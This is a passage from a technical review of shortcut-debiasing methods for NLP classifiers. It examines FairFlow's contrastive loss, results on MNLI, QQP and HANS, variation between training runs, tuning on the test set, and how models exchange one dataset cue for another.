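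Two papers from January 2021 tested the idea on scrambled sentences. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) shuffled the words of each MNLI pair in 100 ways. For more than 98% of the pairs, RoBERTa gave the correct label to at least one shuffled version. After training that maximised entropy on one shuffled copy of each pair, this share fell to 32.8%, about what a model would get by giving every shuffled pair the same label. Accuracy on intact MNLI pairs did not fall. On ANLI, whose annotators tried to fool strong models, accuracy rose by 1.4 points on one part and fell by 1.3 and 2.5 points on the other two.

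Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, damaged inputs in nine ways, including sorting their words alphabetically. With an entropy penalty on these inputs, accuracy on ordinary examples sometimes fell by more than a point. They also added an "invalid" label, and RoBERTa then recognised 97.1% of the damaged MNLI examples.

This last result points to a weakness in the approach as a debiasing method. Damaged inputs are easy to recognise, so a model can learn to be undecided about them and still use the word "not" as a shortcut whenever a sentence looks normal. The mixed ANLI results are consistent with this. Evaluations therefore need to test separately whether training for uncertainty on damaged inputs changes how a model handles intact ones.

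### Six ways to damage an example

FairFlow uses six kinds of damage:

| View | What it does |
|---|---|
| DropPremise | Removes the premise |
| DropHypothesis | Removes the hypothesis |
| HalfHalf | Removes a random half of the tokens in each sentence |
| Shuffle | Puts the tokens in random order |
| DropLayer | Uses only the first two of BERT's twelve layers |
| DestroyRep | Sets 90% of the values in the final representation to zero |

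The first four change the text, and Cheng and Amiri call them explicit. The other two, which they call implicit, leave the text intact and damage how the model processes it. Like the weak models of 2020 and 2021, DropLayer relies on the idea that a shallow network mostly picks up easy patterns. Its shallow network is part of the main model, so there is no second model to train. DestroyRep keeps about 77 of the 768 numbers that BERT normally uses to represent a pair.

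All views share the main model's encoder. Each view's representation then goes through its own small network, called a head, which produces one logit per label. A separate classifier handles the intact input and is the one used after training.

### The batch and the loss

FairFlow's contrastive loss compares logits, whereas debiasing contrastive learning compared representations.

With a single kind of damage, a batch of $n$ examples grows to $2n + 1$ items. Cheng and Amiri use 32 examples per batch, which gives 65 items:

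- 32 intact examples, in one group per label. On MNLI, that makes three groups of about 11.
- 32 damaged copies, which all go into a fourth group whatever their original label.
- One dummy item, also in the fourth group, whose values are fixed and equal for every label.

The loss treats items in the same group as positives and all other items as negatives:

$$L_{\text{debias}} = \sum_{i \in I} \frac{-1}{|G(i)|} \sum_{j \in G(i)} \log \frac{e^{z_i \cdot z_j/\tau}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{z_i \cdot z_k/\tau}}$$

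Here $I$ is the batch, $G(i)$ is the group of item $i$, $z_i$ contains the item's logits, and $\tau$ is the temperature. The dummy item is meant to draw the damaged copies towards a uniform prediction. The full training loss is the cross-entropy on the intact examples plus 0.1 times $L_{\text{debias}}$. As in debiasing contrastive learning, every intact example keeps its full weight in the cross-entropy.

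### Does the loss reward uncertainty?

The answer depends on a detail the paper leaves out. If a model gives one damaged pair the logits (3, 0, 0) and another the logits (1, 1, 1), only the second prediction is undecided.

| Measure | Logits (3, 0, 0) | Logits (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.91, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Dot product with (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| The same, with both vectors scaled to length 1 | 0.58 | 1 |
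| Entropy | 0.37 | 1.10 |

The dot product of the logits with a uniform vector depends only on their sum. Adding the same nonzero number to every logit changes the sum but not the softmax probabilities, so a plain dot product with the dummy item cannot measure how undecided a prediction is.

Scaling the vectors to length 1 (normalising them) solves this problem. Four groups that are as far apart as possible in three dimensions lie at the corners of a tetrahedron. If the damaged copies point in the direction (1, 1, 1), the three labels can take the directions (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). The model is then undecided on the damaged copies and clearly favours the correct label for each intact example.

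Cheng and Amiri's formula contains a plain dot product. They don't mention normalising the vectors or give the value of $\tau$ in the main text or the appendix. Their public repository doesn't settle either point, because it contains only a description of the method and a note that the code is still being cleaned up. The supervised contrastive loss that they adapted normally uses vectors of length 1, so they may have left normalisation out of the description.

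Without normalisation, the loss could still discourage some confident predictions by pushing damaged copies away from intact examples. If intact entailed pairs have logits of (4, 0, 0), a damaged copy at (3, 0, 0) has a dot product of 12 with them, compared with 4 for a copy at (1, 1, 1). But a copy can move away from the intact groups without becoming undecided. The entropy term that Feng and colleagues used avoids this problem by measuring uncertainty directly.

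The separate heads create another problem that normalisation would not solve. A head can produce a uniform prediction by ignoring its input and always giving equal logits. The encoder would then learn nothing from the damaged copies, and the classifier for intact inputs could remain as confident as before when given only a hypothesis. Sinha and colleagues avoided this by applying the entropy term to the model's ordinary predictions, and then checked the finished model on shuffled pairs. Cheng and Amiri report no such check, so it is unknown whether a model trained with FairFlow is undecided on damaged inputs.

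### Results on three tasks

Cheng and Amiri fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 on MNLI, QQP and PGR, a dataset where the task is to decide whether a sentence links a gene to a human trait or symptom. The usual way of building stress tests doesn't suit PGR, so its stress test uses examples where both the gene and the trait appear fewer than five times in the training data. PGR has no out-of-domain or transfer test.

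The table shows averages over the three models and the available datasets. The scores are accuracy for MNLI and F1 for the other two. READ is a 2023 method that applies product of experts to a model's attention, the mechanism that relates words to each other.

| Method | In-domain | Stress | Out-of-domain | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 79.1 | 60.1 | 53.7 | 71.9 |
| Kernel whitening | 79.0 | 59.3 | 55.7 | 74.0 |
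| Product of experts, hypothesis only | 78.3 | 59.8 | 56.8 | 74.0 |
| READ | 76.9 | 60.9 | 58.5 | 71.7 |
| FairFlow | 80.5 | 64.7 | 60.5 | 76.0 |

FairFlow scored highest in every column. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the earlier methods raised the out-of-domain score, barely changed the stress score, and lowered the in-domain score, though only slightly for kernel whitening. FairFlow raised the in-domain score for all nine combinations of model and dataset, possibly because its contrastive loss also pulls together intact examples with the same label, which gives the model extra training on the original task.

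The averages hide large differences between models. The next table shows each model's gain over ordinary fine-tuning, in points.

| Model | In-domain | Stress | Out-of-domain | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.3 | 9.5 | 9.2 | 3.8 |
| RoBERTa | 1.1 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-2 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 8.4 |
| Average | 1.4 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 4.1 |

Much of the average gain on the stress tests comes from one result. BERT's F1 on the QQP stress test rose 19.1 points, from 59.3 to 78.4. The average gain over the other eight combinations of model and dataset is 2.8 points, and the median over all nine is 1.9.

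GPT-2's large transfer gain also comes mostly from one test, the older paraphrase dataset MRPC, where its score rose from 65.1 to 80.4. The other six debiasing methods in the comparison also raised this score by 10 to 15 points, with product of experts reaching 80.1, so the fine-tuned baseline may have been unusually weak on MRPC.

The paper's introduction reports larger gains of 10.2 points on average on the stress tests and 3.7 on transfer. These are close to BERT's gains of 9.5 and 3.75, so they may come from an earlier version of the experiments that used only BERT. The discussion of the results similarly reports that the product-of-experts version of FairFlow beats ordinary product of experts by 9.5 points on the stress tests. That matches the results for BERT, but the difference in the three-model averages is 3.9. The better estimate of the method's effect across models is 4.6 points.

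FairFlow's out-of-domain results are good but not exceptional. It raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 60.7% to 68.4%, about the same level that debiasing contrastive learning reached in 2022 and several other methods reached in 2020 and 2021. Some of the competing methods did worse in Cheng and Amiri's tests than in their own papers. Kernel whitening left BERT at 60.5% on HANS, though its developers had reported 70.1%. IEGDB, a 2023 method with no available code, scored 67.2% when Cheng and Amiri tried to reproduce it, compared with a published 72.4%. If the published figures are right, both methods beat FairFlow on HANS.

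FairFlow appears to add little training time. Training on MNLI took 4.9 hours, compared with 4.2 for ordinary fine-tuning, 5.5 for product of experts and 6.3 for kernel whitening. However, the 4.9-hour figure may not apply to the version with all six views. Each explicit view requires another pass through the encoder, and four extra passes should increase training time by far more than 17%, even though some of the inputs are shorter. The table of training times also lists only two extra heads. DropLayer and DestroyRep add almost no computation because they reuse the pass for the intact input.

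### Which part of the method helps

Cheng and Amiri also tried the biased views with two older losses, product of experts and debiased focal loss.

| Loss used with the biased views | In-domain | Stress | Out-of-domain | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of experts | 79.4 | 63.7 | 59.1 | 75.0 |
| Debiased focal loss | 79.9 | 64.2 | 59.6 | 75.0 |
| Contrastive loss | 80.5 | 64.7 | 60.5 | 76.0 |

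The older losses normally need a biased prediction that is as accurate as possible, while the contrastive loss trains the model to be undecided on biased views. The product-of-experts version still achieves 3.6 of the 4.6 points gained on the stress tests and 5.4 of the 6.8 points gained out-of-domain. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from using several views of the data, and less from training the model to be undecided.

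A simpler way to use the damaged text is to add it to the training data with the label "not entailment". This raised ordinary BERT's accuracy on MNLI's stress test from 55.8% to 59.1%, compared with 63.6% for FairFlow, but hardly changed its HANS score (60.7% to 61.0%). Adding damaged examples can therefore explain some of FairFlow's gain on the stress test but not its gain on HANS.

Cheng and Amiri trained BERT on MNLI with each view alone and with each one removed from the full set. Any single view raised the stress score by 4 to 5 points over the baseline. DestroyRep did best, with 62.3% on the stress test and 66.5% on HANS. DropPremise and DropHypothesis had nearly equal effects, which Cheng and Amiri take as evidence that MNLI's premises may contain about as much bias as its hypotheses. That would be surprising, because the workers wrote only the hypotheses and each premise normally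 appears with all three labels. More likely, the two views help for reasons other than the cues they expose.

In this experiment's reported results, for each of the four explicit views, the model trained with only that view has the same in-domain, stress and transfer scores as the model trained with every view except that one. For instance, both Shuffle models score 84.8%, 62.1% and 80.0%. Four such matches are very unlikely to be chance, so one set of figures is probably a copying error.

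The HANS scores do differ, but they don't rise steadily with the number of views. Models with one view average 65.3%, models with five average 63.4%, and the model with all six scores 68.4%. If every view helped, as Cheng and Amiri conclude, five should do better than one. Random variation between training runs is a simpler explanation. The baseline in this experiment also scores 56.2% on HANS, while the fine-tuned BERT in the main results scores 60.7%.

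### How much could be chance

Cheng and Amiri report no repeated runs or significance tests. The standard deviations they give measure how much a method's accuracy varies across types of stress test. The standard deviation is 9.3 points for ordinary fine-tuning and 5.1 for FairFlow, which suggests that FairFlow performs more evenly across different kinds of difficulty.

Korakakis and colleagues trained BERT five times on MNLI and QQP and used similar tests, so their results give a rough estimate of the missing variation between runs. With ordinary fine-tuning, the standard deviations for MNLI were 0.3 points in-domain, 0.8 on the stress test and 1.3 on HANS. For QQP, they were 0.5 in-domain, 1.8 on the stress test and 0.6 on PAWS. Given this variation, BERT's gains of 7.7 points on HANS and 7.8 on MNLI's stress test are probably real. Its in-domain gain of 0.5 points on MNLI could easily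 be due to chance, as could many of the stress-test gains for RoBERTa and GPT-2, most of which are below 2 points.

The direction of the results is more convincing than their size. FairFlow beat ordinary fine-tuning in all 30 comparisons of model and test set. Each trained model was evaluated on several test sets, so the comparisons are not independent, but chance alone would still rarely produce such a consistent result. Choosing settings by their test scores could produce it, though, and Cheng and Amiri don't explain how they chose the weight of 0.1 or the shares of tokens and values to remove.

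FairFlow's gain also depends on the strength of the baseline. On MNLI's stress test, ordinary BERT scored 55.8% in Cheng and Amiri's experiments but 62.9% in Korakakis and colleagues' experiments, which is less than a point below FairFlow's 63.6%. The two groups may have combined the types of stress test differently, so this doesn't prove that the gain is an artefact, but it makes an independent comparison more important.

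No such comparison seems to exist yet. Korakakis and colleagues cite FairFlow but leave it out of their main comparisons. Their method, InterpoLL, raised BERT's stress scores by 3.6 points on MNLI and 7.0 on QQP, both statistically significant improvements.

### When a damaged input still determines the label

One objection to undecided learning is that some damaged inputs still contain enough evidence for an answer. The hypothesis "Some people exist" follows from almost any premise that mentions a person, so a reader may be able to judge it without knowing which premise was given. A uniform prediction would be wrong for such inputs, and training towards it could teach the model to ignore good evidence.

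Cheng and Amiri acknowledge that one part of an input is sometimes enough and that staying undecided "may seem counter-intuitive" in such cases. They argue that training for uncertainty on incomplete inputs reduces the risk of biased predictions and can make the model more robust. Training this way means accepting some wrong targets for the sake of a better model overall. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the targets are wrong, which differs between the views.

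Experiments with people give some support to a uniform target for shuffled text. Two experts who labeled 200 shuffled MNLI pairs for Sinha and colleagues got 58% and 38% right, compared with 33% for guessing. Gupta and colleagues had online workers label inputs damaged in nine ways, and the workers got 35% right, compared with 77% for the originals.

Models can extract more from the same words. When Gupta and colleagues trained RoBERTa only on MNLI examples with shuffled words, it kept about 97% of its usual accuracy on normal examples. They conclude that models rely on the wrong kind of evidence, which is clearly a danger for pairs like those in HANS. But the result also shows that the words in an MNLI pair usually reveal a lot about the label, even without their order. Some of that information is legitimate, as when the premise is about a dog and the hypothesis mentions a cat.

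Cheng and Amiri shuffle the hypothesis "Fun for adults but not children" into "children fun adults but for not". The original hypothesis contradicts the premise "Fun for children", but the same words can also form "Fun for children but not adults", which the premise neither entails nor contradicts. A careful reader of the shuffled version would divide the probability between contradiction and neutral and give entailment very little, so neither a confident prediction nor a uniform one is quite right.

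Shortened text raises the same difficulty. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the full premise and a shortened hypothesis identified 61% of contradictions, 53% of neutral pairs and 28% of entailed ones. They averaged 47%, which is above chance but well below their 69% on intact pairs. Some may simply have avoided answering "entailment" when a hypothesis made no sense.

A uniform target also ignores how common each label is. Since 37% of QQP's pairs are duplicates, someone who sees only one of the two questions should give "duplicate" a probability of about 37%, but FairFlow's target is 50%. This problem does not arise on MNLI, where the labels are almost equally common.

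The objection is strongest for the two implicit views, because the model receives the complete input. With DropLayer, a pair that two layers can solve may simply be easy, and the penalty could then discourage the early layers from encoding information that the later ones need. DestroyRep removes most of the network's values and trains the model to give no answer, which could discourage it from storing useful evidence in several places. Dropout, a standard training technique, instead sets a small random share of the values to zero and still trains the model to give the right answer, so that it doesn't depend on any one value.

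The results give little sign of such harm, since in-domain scores rose for every model and DestroyRep was the best single view. But this doesn't show that the targets are appropriate. The separate heads may absorb most of the targets' effect, and the in-domain tests contain only complete inputs. A better test would use incomplete inputs that people can still label with confidence, and check whether a model trained with FairFlow labels them correctly as often as an ordinary model does.

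## What the gains cost in-domain and what they measure

Debiasing methods vary widely in how much they lower in-domain accuracy. Cheng and Amiri report no loss with FairFlow, while product of experts with a weak model lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI by almost four points. Whether a loss is avoidable depends on how well a model can predict the labels without the shortcut.

### When a cost is unavoidable

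Suppose a task has two equally common labels and a model can use two features. The task feature points to the correct label in 80% of examples and the shortcut in 90%, and their errors are independent.

| Which feature is right | Share of examples |
|---|---|
| Both | 72% |
| Only the shortcut | 18% |
| Only the task feature | 8% |
| Neither | 2% |

When the shortcut and the task feature disagree, the shortcut is right more than twice as often, so the best in-domain rule always follows the shortcut. That rule scores 90% in-domain but 10% on a test set where the shortcut is right only 10% of the time. A robust rule that follows only the task feature scores 80% on both. No training method can score 90% in-domain and 80% on that test set here, because the only way to reach 90% in-domain is to follow the shortcut.

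If the task feature is always right, the robust rule of following it scores 100% on both test sets. With only two features, this rule loses no in-domain accuracy as long as the task feature is more reliable than the shortcut.

Most datasets fall between these cases because their evidence is conclusive in some examples and weak in others. Suppose the evidence settles 90% of examples and leaves 10% open, and a cue matches the recorded label in 90% of the open ones. A model that uses the cue only for the open examples scores 99%, while one that guesses on them scores 95%. If the cue reverses, the first model drops to 91% and the second stays at 95%. The model that ignores the cue therefore scores four points lower in-domain and four points higher after the reversal.

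### Which case the datasets resemble

An example can be open because its label is doubtful or because the model can't use the evidence, and MNLI has both kinds. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times and tested every run on the same 9,815 pairs. All 100 runs got the same 6,526 pairs right and the same 526 wrong.

Some of the 526 pairs arguably have the wrong label. In one pair labeled entailment, the premise gives the share of a hospital company's beds that are empty, and the hypothesis attributes that figure to a report the premise never mentions. Other pairs have a clear answer that requires counting or world knowledge, such as knowing that nodding is different from shaking one's head. Even if all 526 labels were wrong, they would make up only 5.4% of the set. Online workers score about 92% on MNLI, compared with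 84% for BERT, so much of what BERT gets wrong is probably answerable.

A cue helps a model predict the label both when the label is doubtful and when the model can't work out the example. A stronger model can work out more examples, so it should lose less from debiasing. The evidence is mixed. In *Looking at the Overlooked*, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) found that product of experts lowered BERT's MNLI score by 4.2 points and RoBERTa's by 2.6, but another method lowered BERT's by 1.5 and RoBERTa's by 1.6.

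The in-domain loss also depends on how strong the cues are. A classifier using only overlap features can correctly label almost 80% of QQP's training pairs, and some of QQP's labels are subjective. The best-known cues in MNLI and FEVER predict a smaller share of labels, though those datasets also have three labels instead of two. Of the three datasets, QQP is therefore the most likely to have an unavoidable loss in accuracy, while most of the loss on MNLI should be avoidable.

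### Nine ways to train BERT

Li and colleagues compared divergence-based regularization (DBR) with published results for other methods. The table below shows most of their comparison, ordered by MNLI accuracy. Debiasing masks switch off some of a trained model's weights with the help of a weak model. The FEVER-Symmetric scores are for the second version of that test.

| Method | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric | QQP | PAWS |
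|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 84.5 | 62.4 | 85.6 | 63.1 | 91.0 | 33.5 |
| DBR | 84.5 | 68.6 | 86.4 | 66.4 | 90.7 | 41.8 |
| Learned-mixin | 84.3 | 64.0 | 83.3 | 64.9 | 86.6 | 56.8 |
| Debiasing contrastive learning | 84.2 | 68.3 | 87.1 | 68.4 | n/a | n/a |
| Confidence regularization | 83.9 | 67.7 | 87.9 | 66.1 | 89.0 | 43.0 |
| Debiasing masks | 81.8 | 68.7 | 84.6 | 64.9 | n/a | n/a |
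| Reweighting | 81.4 | 68.6 | 87.2 | 65.6 | 85.2 | 57.4 |
| Soft label encoding | 81.2 | 68.1 | 87.5 | 66.9 | n/a | n/a |
| Product of experts | 80.7 | 68.5 | 85.4 | 65.3 | n/a | n/a |

Debiased models that lose more in-domain accuracy on MNLI are not more robust. Seven of the eight score between 67.7% and 68.7% on HANS, although their MNLI scores range from 80.7% to 84.5%. The larger losses therefore look like a side effect of the training methods, as expected for a dataset where the task evidence is usually clear.

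On QQP, the pattern is the opposite, and methods that score higher in-domain score lower on PAWS. DBR keeps almost all of BERT's in-domain accuracy but still does worse than random guessing on PAWS. Reweighting gains 23.9 points on PAWS and loses 5.8 on QQP, but its PAWS accuracy of 57.4% is below the roughly 69% that a model would get by always answering "not a paraphrase". These results are consistent with QQP having a strong cue, though they don't prove that the trade-off is unavoidable. A method that taught BERT to use word order better could improve both scores.

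Several debiasing methods raise in-domain accuracy on FEVER. Discouraging a model from using a predictive cue can't raise the best possible in-domain score, so the gains must come from something else, possibly the softer training targets that some methods use. Utama and colleagues found that training BERT on a teacher's unmodified probabilities, with no debiasing, raised its in-domain accuracy on MNLI slightly, from 84.3% to 84.6%.

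The rows come from different papers, so small differences between them mean little. Li and colleagues took the reweighting, product-of-experts and confidence regularization results from Utama and colleagues' work on unknown biases, where ordinary BERT scored 61.5% on HANS instead of 62.4%. Against that baseline, the three methods gained 7.1, 7.0 and 6.2 points on HANS, while DBR gained 6.2 over its own. For QQP and PAWS, Utama and colleagues report F1 for each label rather than the accuracies in the table.

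Li and colleagues also trained DBR for 12 passes over the data, whereas three is typical. Longer training alone can raise HANS scores, though Rajaee and colleagues gained only 1.9 points by training BERT for 20 passes. In Li and colleagues' table, debiasing masks score 0.1 points higher than DBR on HANS and reweighting ties with DBR, although the paper says DBR beats all the other methods.

### One recipe, very different models

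A difference of a tenth of a point is far too small to rank methods on HANS. The 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues trained differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. Their results on the non-entailed HANS pairs nevertheless varied widely:

| Test | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% | under 0.5 |
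| HANS, lexical overlap | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 |
| HANS, subsequence | 1% | 14% | 5% | 2 |
| HANS, constituent | 3% | 24% | 13% | 4 |

The models varied most on some of the simplest sentences, and their in-domain accuracy did not predict this variation. On pairs like "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not entail the second, one model was wrong every time and another was right 66% of the time.

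The lexical overlap pairs are one of six equally large groups in HANS, so a standard deviation of 12 points on them adds about two points of variation to the overall score. If two teams each trained the same method five times and averaged their overall scores, a standard deviation of two points per run would make their averages differ by more than 2.5 points about once in 20 comparisons. This variation between runs could explain most of the differences between debiasing methods, but not the gains of six or seven points over ordinary BERT.

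Some variation between training runs is luck with particular test examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this luck from real differences between models. The study fine-tuned BERT 1,000 times on MRPC, a paraphrase dataset. The error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points on an unlimited supply of similar examples. For the larger version of BERT, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of its variation came from real differences between models.

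The variation on HANS must also be mostly real, because with 5,000 non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, luck with individual examples would account for less than a point. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on the same 100 models, which found that those that handle syntax and those that ignore word order lie in separate regions of low training loss. Chance early in fine-tuning may decide which region a model reaches. McCoy and colleagues suggest that models with stronger built-in preferences, or training data with more varied grammar, would make the outcome more consistent.

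### Choosing settings on the test set

This variation makes it risky to choose a method's settings by their scores on HANS. Suppose a researcher trains one model with each of 20 equally good settings. With a standard deviation of two points, the best model will score about 3.7 points above the settings' true average, and the researcher would report that gap as an improvement. On the lexical overlap pairs alone, where the standard deviation is 12 points, the gap will be about 22 points.

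In-domain validation data contains the same cues as the training data, so it favours settings that leave the shortcut in place. For example, when Utama and colleagues annealed too far, the model lost robustness on PAWS, which QQP scores alone would not have revealed. Someone has to decide how much in-domain accuracy to give up, and they can't do so using only data from the same source.

Utama and colleagues avoided tuning on the test set by choosing their shallow model's settings using only the training data. Researchers can also tune on one out-of-domain test and report results on another, provided the two tests weren't built the same way.

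Tuning on the test set doesn't always inflate the result. Clark and colleagues tuned learned-mixin's entropy penalty on HANS and gained 3.8 points over their baseline, and Utama and colleagues gained the same amount with a default penalty. Tuning can matter much more, as it did for Just Train Twice on bird photos.

### Better on one label, worse on the other

An average score on HANS can also hide large, opposite changes in accuracy on entailed and non-entailed pairs, which Rajaee and colleagues report separately. One of their methods fine-tunes BERT on MNLI as usual, then trains it for a few more passes on about 66,000 "forgettable" examples. These are training examples that a simple network never learns, or learns and then gets wrong again.

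| BERT trained with | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed | Sum of the two HANS scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.2 | 98.5 | 29.3 | 127.8 |
| 20 passes | 83.4 | 99.0 | 32.6 | 131.6 |
| Forgettable examples | 82.7 | 91.8 | 55.9 | 147.7 |
| Product of experts | 80.0 | 71.6 | 62.2 | 133.8 |

The sum in the last column helps to show whether a model got better at telling entailed pairs from non-entailed ones or just answered "entailment" less often. A model that ignores its input has an expected sum of 100, however often it answers "entailment". Product of experts raised accuracy on the non-entailed pairs by 33 points but the sum by only 6, because BERT now got more than a quarter of the entailed pairs wrong. The entailed pairs include ones as simple as "Happy professors mentioned the lawyer", which entails "Professors mentioned the lawyer". The forgettable examples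 raised the sum by 20 points.

There is a similar trade-off on PAWS. In Utama and colleagues' experiments, product of experts raised accuracy on non-paraphrases by 40 points but lowered accuracy on paraphrases by about 26.

The sum is an imperfect measure, because a model that almost always answers "entailment" may improve it just by having a higher confidence threshold for that answer. A useful control would be to raise this threshold for ordinary BERT and see how much of the gain appears without any debiasing. If a threshold achieves the same result, the debiased model has not necessarily learned more about syntax, though arguably a model that answers "entailment" too readily should still be corrected.

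Rajaee and colleagues also tested the models on WANLI, an inference dataset that GPT-3 wrote and people filtered. Product of experts raised BERT's accuracy from 56.9% to 71.6%, the largest gain in their comparison. This is good evidence that the effect extends beyond HANS's templates, but they merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label, so a general tendency to answer "entailment" less often could account for part of the gain.

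### The other end of the overlap scale

HANS contains only pairs with full word overlap. To study pairs with less overlap, Rajaee and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI and sorted SNLI's pairs by the share of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise.

| Share of hypothesis words in the premise | Accuracy, entailed | Accuracy, not entailed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7% | 13.3% |
| At least 80%, but not all | 92.9% | 83.0% |
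| 40% to 60% | 74.2% | 91.9% |
| Under 20%, but not none | 55.5% | 96.7% |
| None | 61.6% | 95.2% |

BERT's strong bias towards predicting "entailment" disappears as soon as one or two words differ. When the two sentences share few words, BERT is biased towards "not entailed", so it often misses entailed pairs such as "A couple sits in the grass" and "People are outside". Rajaee and colleagues call this the reverse bias. None of the three debiasing methods they tested reduced it noticeably, though two had greatly improved accuracy on the non-entailed HANS pairs.

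Bias may not explain all of the gap at low overlap. Recognising entailment between sentences with no words in common takes more knowledge of word meanings, and Rajaee and colleagues acknowledge that SNLI has some wrong labels, especially in small groups like this one. Still, the result shows that HANS is a narrow test, because a method can improve performance at one extreme of a single biased feature without improving it across the rest of the range.

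They also tested which forgettable examples mattered. Removing the 782 non-entailed pairs with full overlap lowered the HANS score only from 73.8% to 71.7%, which they take as evidence that such counterexamples don't play a primary role. But BERT had already trained on all of MNLI, including those 782 pairs, before the extra passes began, so the experiment shows only that BERT doesn't need to see them again. This doesn't contradict Tu and colleagues' finding that pretrained models need such counterexamples.

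### Exchanging one bias for another

In natural datasets nobody knows every cue, so it is hard to tell whether a debiased model has learned the task or moved to a different shortcut. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, built six small tasks, three with number sequences and three with English sentences, so that they could control both the task and the cues. Each dataset contains two cues, independent of each other and of the task. One is a particular word or number that tends to accompany a label. The other is a match between the two inputs, such as the same final number.

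They debiased BERT against the first cue only and measured how often its predictions agreed with the second, hidden cue. Agreement of 50% means the hidden cue has no influence.

| Task | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which first number is greater | 53% | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| Which sum of five numbers is greater | 61% | 90% | 63% | 56% |
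| Whether a sum is divisible by 7, 11 or 13 | 69% | 100% | 99% | 76% |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 75% | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Logical "and" and "or" | 64% | 90% | 75% | 63% |
| Commonsense pronouns | 73% | 100% | 100% | 65% |

Reweighting and product of experts almost eliminated the influence of the targeted cue, but increased reliance on the hidden cue in all six tasks. Ravichander and colleagues describe this increase as consistent, though confidence regularization reduced reliance on the hidden cue in three tasks. If only the targeted cue had been tested, the methods would have appeared successful despite the increases.

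BERT's reliance shifted most completely from the first cue to the hidden one on tasks it could not do without a cue, such as the divisibility and pronoun tasks. Without either cue, its accuracy on these was about 50%, whatever the training method. Once training stops rewarding the first cue, the hidden cue is the only useful feature left. On the easiest task, where BERT could compare the numbers directly, the hidden cue gained little influence.

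Ravichander and colleagues removed the hidden cue from the training data to test reweighting with no other shortcut available. Reweighting then raised accuracy on the greater-number task from 86.7% to 95.5%, measured on examples without the targeted cue. Accuracy on the pronoun task stayed close to chance. On the logic task, reweighting lowered accuracy from 99.9% to 90.0%, even though the sentences always determine the answer. By the two-feature argument, such a loss is avoidable, so it must come from the training method.

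These datasets are artificial and contain at most two cues. BERT can do much of what MNLI requires, so a complete exchange is less likely there than on the pronoun task. Results on natural data show the same pattern, but less strongly. In Utama and colleagues' experiments, debiasing against overlap slightly lowered accuracy on two of four other inference datasets. In Cheng and Amiri's experiments, debiasing masks raised the average out-of-domain score by 1.3 points but lowered the average stress-test score by 1.4 points.

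Research on social bias in language models has found a similar problem. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) tested four techniques on ten models and found that reducing one kind of stereotype often made others worse. The mechanism may be different, but in both cases, measuring a method's effect on its target reveals little about its other effects.

### Broader benchmarks

HANS, PAWS and FEVER-Symmetric each isolate a known cue. Other benchmarks test models on many datasets that differ from the training data in ordinary ways. *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan et al., 2023) introduced BOSS, which covers five tasks, including inference, sentiment analysis and reading comprehension. For each task, a model trains on one large dataset, such as MNLI or SQuAD, and is tested on three out-of-domain datasets. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2023) is a similar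 benchmark with 13 out-of-domain datasets for eight tasks.

Yuan and colleagues tested established robustness methods on BOSS and found that they sometimes helped but did not significantly outperform ordinary fine-tuning overall. This makes it doubtful that gains on a specialised test carry over to unfamiliar text in general.

Debiasing may still achieve its aim despite this result, because a dataset from another source may contain the same cues as the training data. A model that stops using those cues then gains nothing on that dataset and may lose accuracy. Specialised tests can detect changes that BOSS would miss, but BOSS is useful for checking whether those changes matter on a wider range of text. A convincing evaluation would include both, with several training runs and separate scores for each label.

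BOSS also appears to contradict a trade-off. The survey *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024) summarises its results as a positive correlation between in-domain performance and out-of-domain robustness, whereas on QQP and PAWS the two move in opposite directions. The results differ because comparisons between models mostly reflect how well each one can do the task, while comparisons between debiasing methods hold the model fixed and change how much it relies on a cue. A more capable model tends to do better both in-domain and out-of-domain.

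In Rajaee and colleagues' experiments, RoBERTa scored 87.2% on MNLI and 73.3% on HANS after ordinary fine-tuning, higher on both than any debiased BERT in Li and colleagues' table. Debiasing RoBERTa with extra training on forgettable examples raised its HANS score further, to 78.9%, but lowered its MNLI score by 1.6 points.

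## 2023 to 2026: Shortcuts in large models that are prompted and post-trained

The debiasing methods compared so far all require a labelled training set in which researchers can look for cues, but most people now use language models without fine-tuning them. They write a prompt that describes the task, either with no solved examples (zero-shot) or with a few (few-shot), and the model generates an answer.

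A prompted model can pick up cues from three places:

- **The prompt's examples.** With only a handful of them, an irrelevant word can easily line up with a label by accident.
- **Pretraining text.** A question may resemble a famous one that appears on thousands of web pages with the same answer.
- **Post-training data.** Developers combine many datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour, and each dataset has its own style of question.

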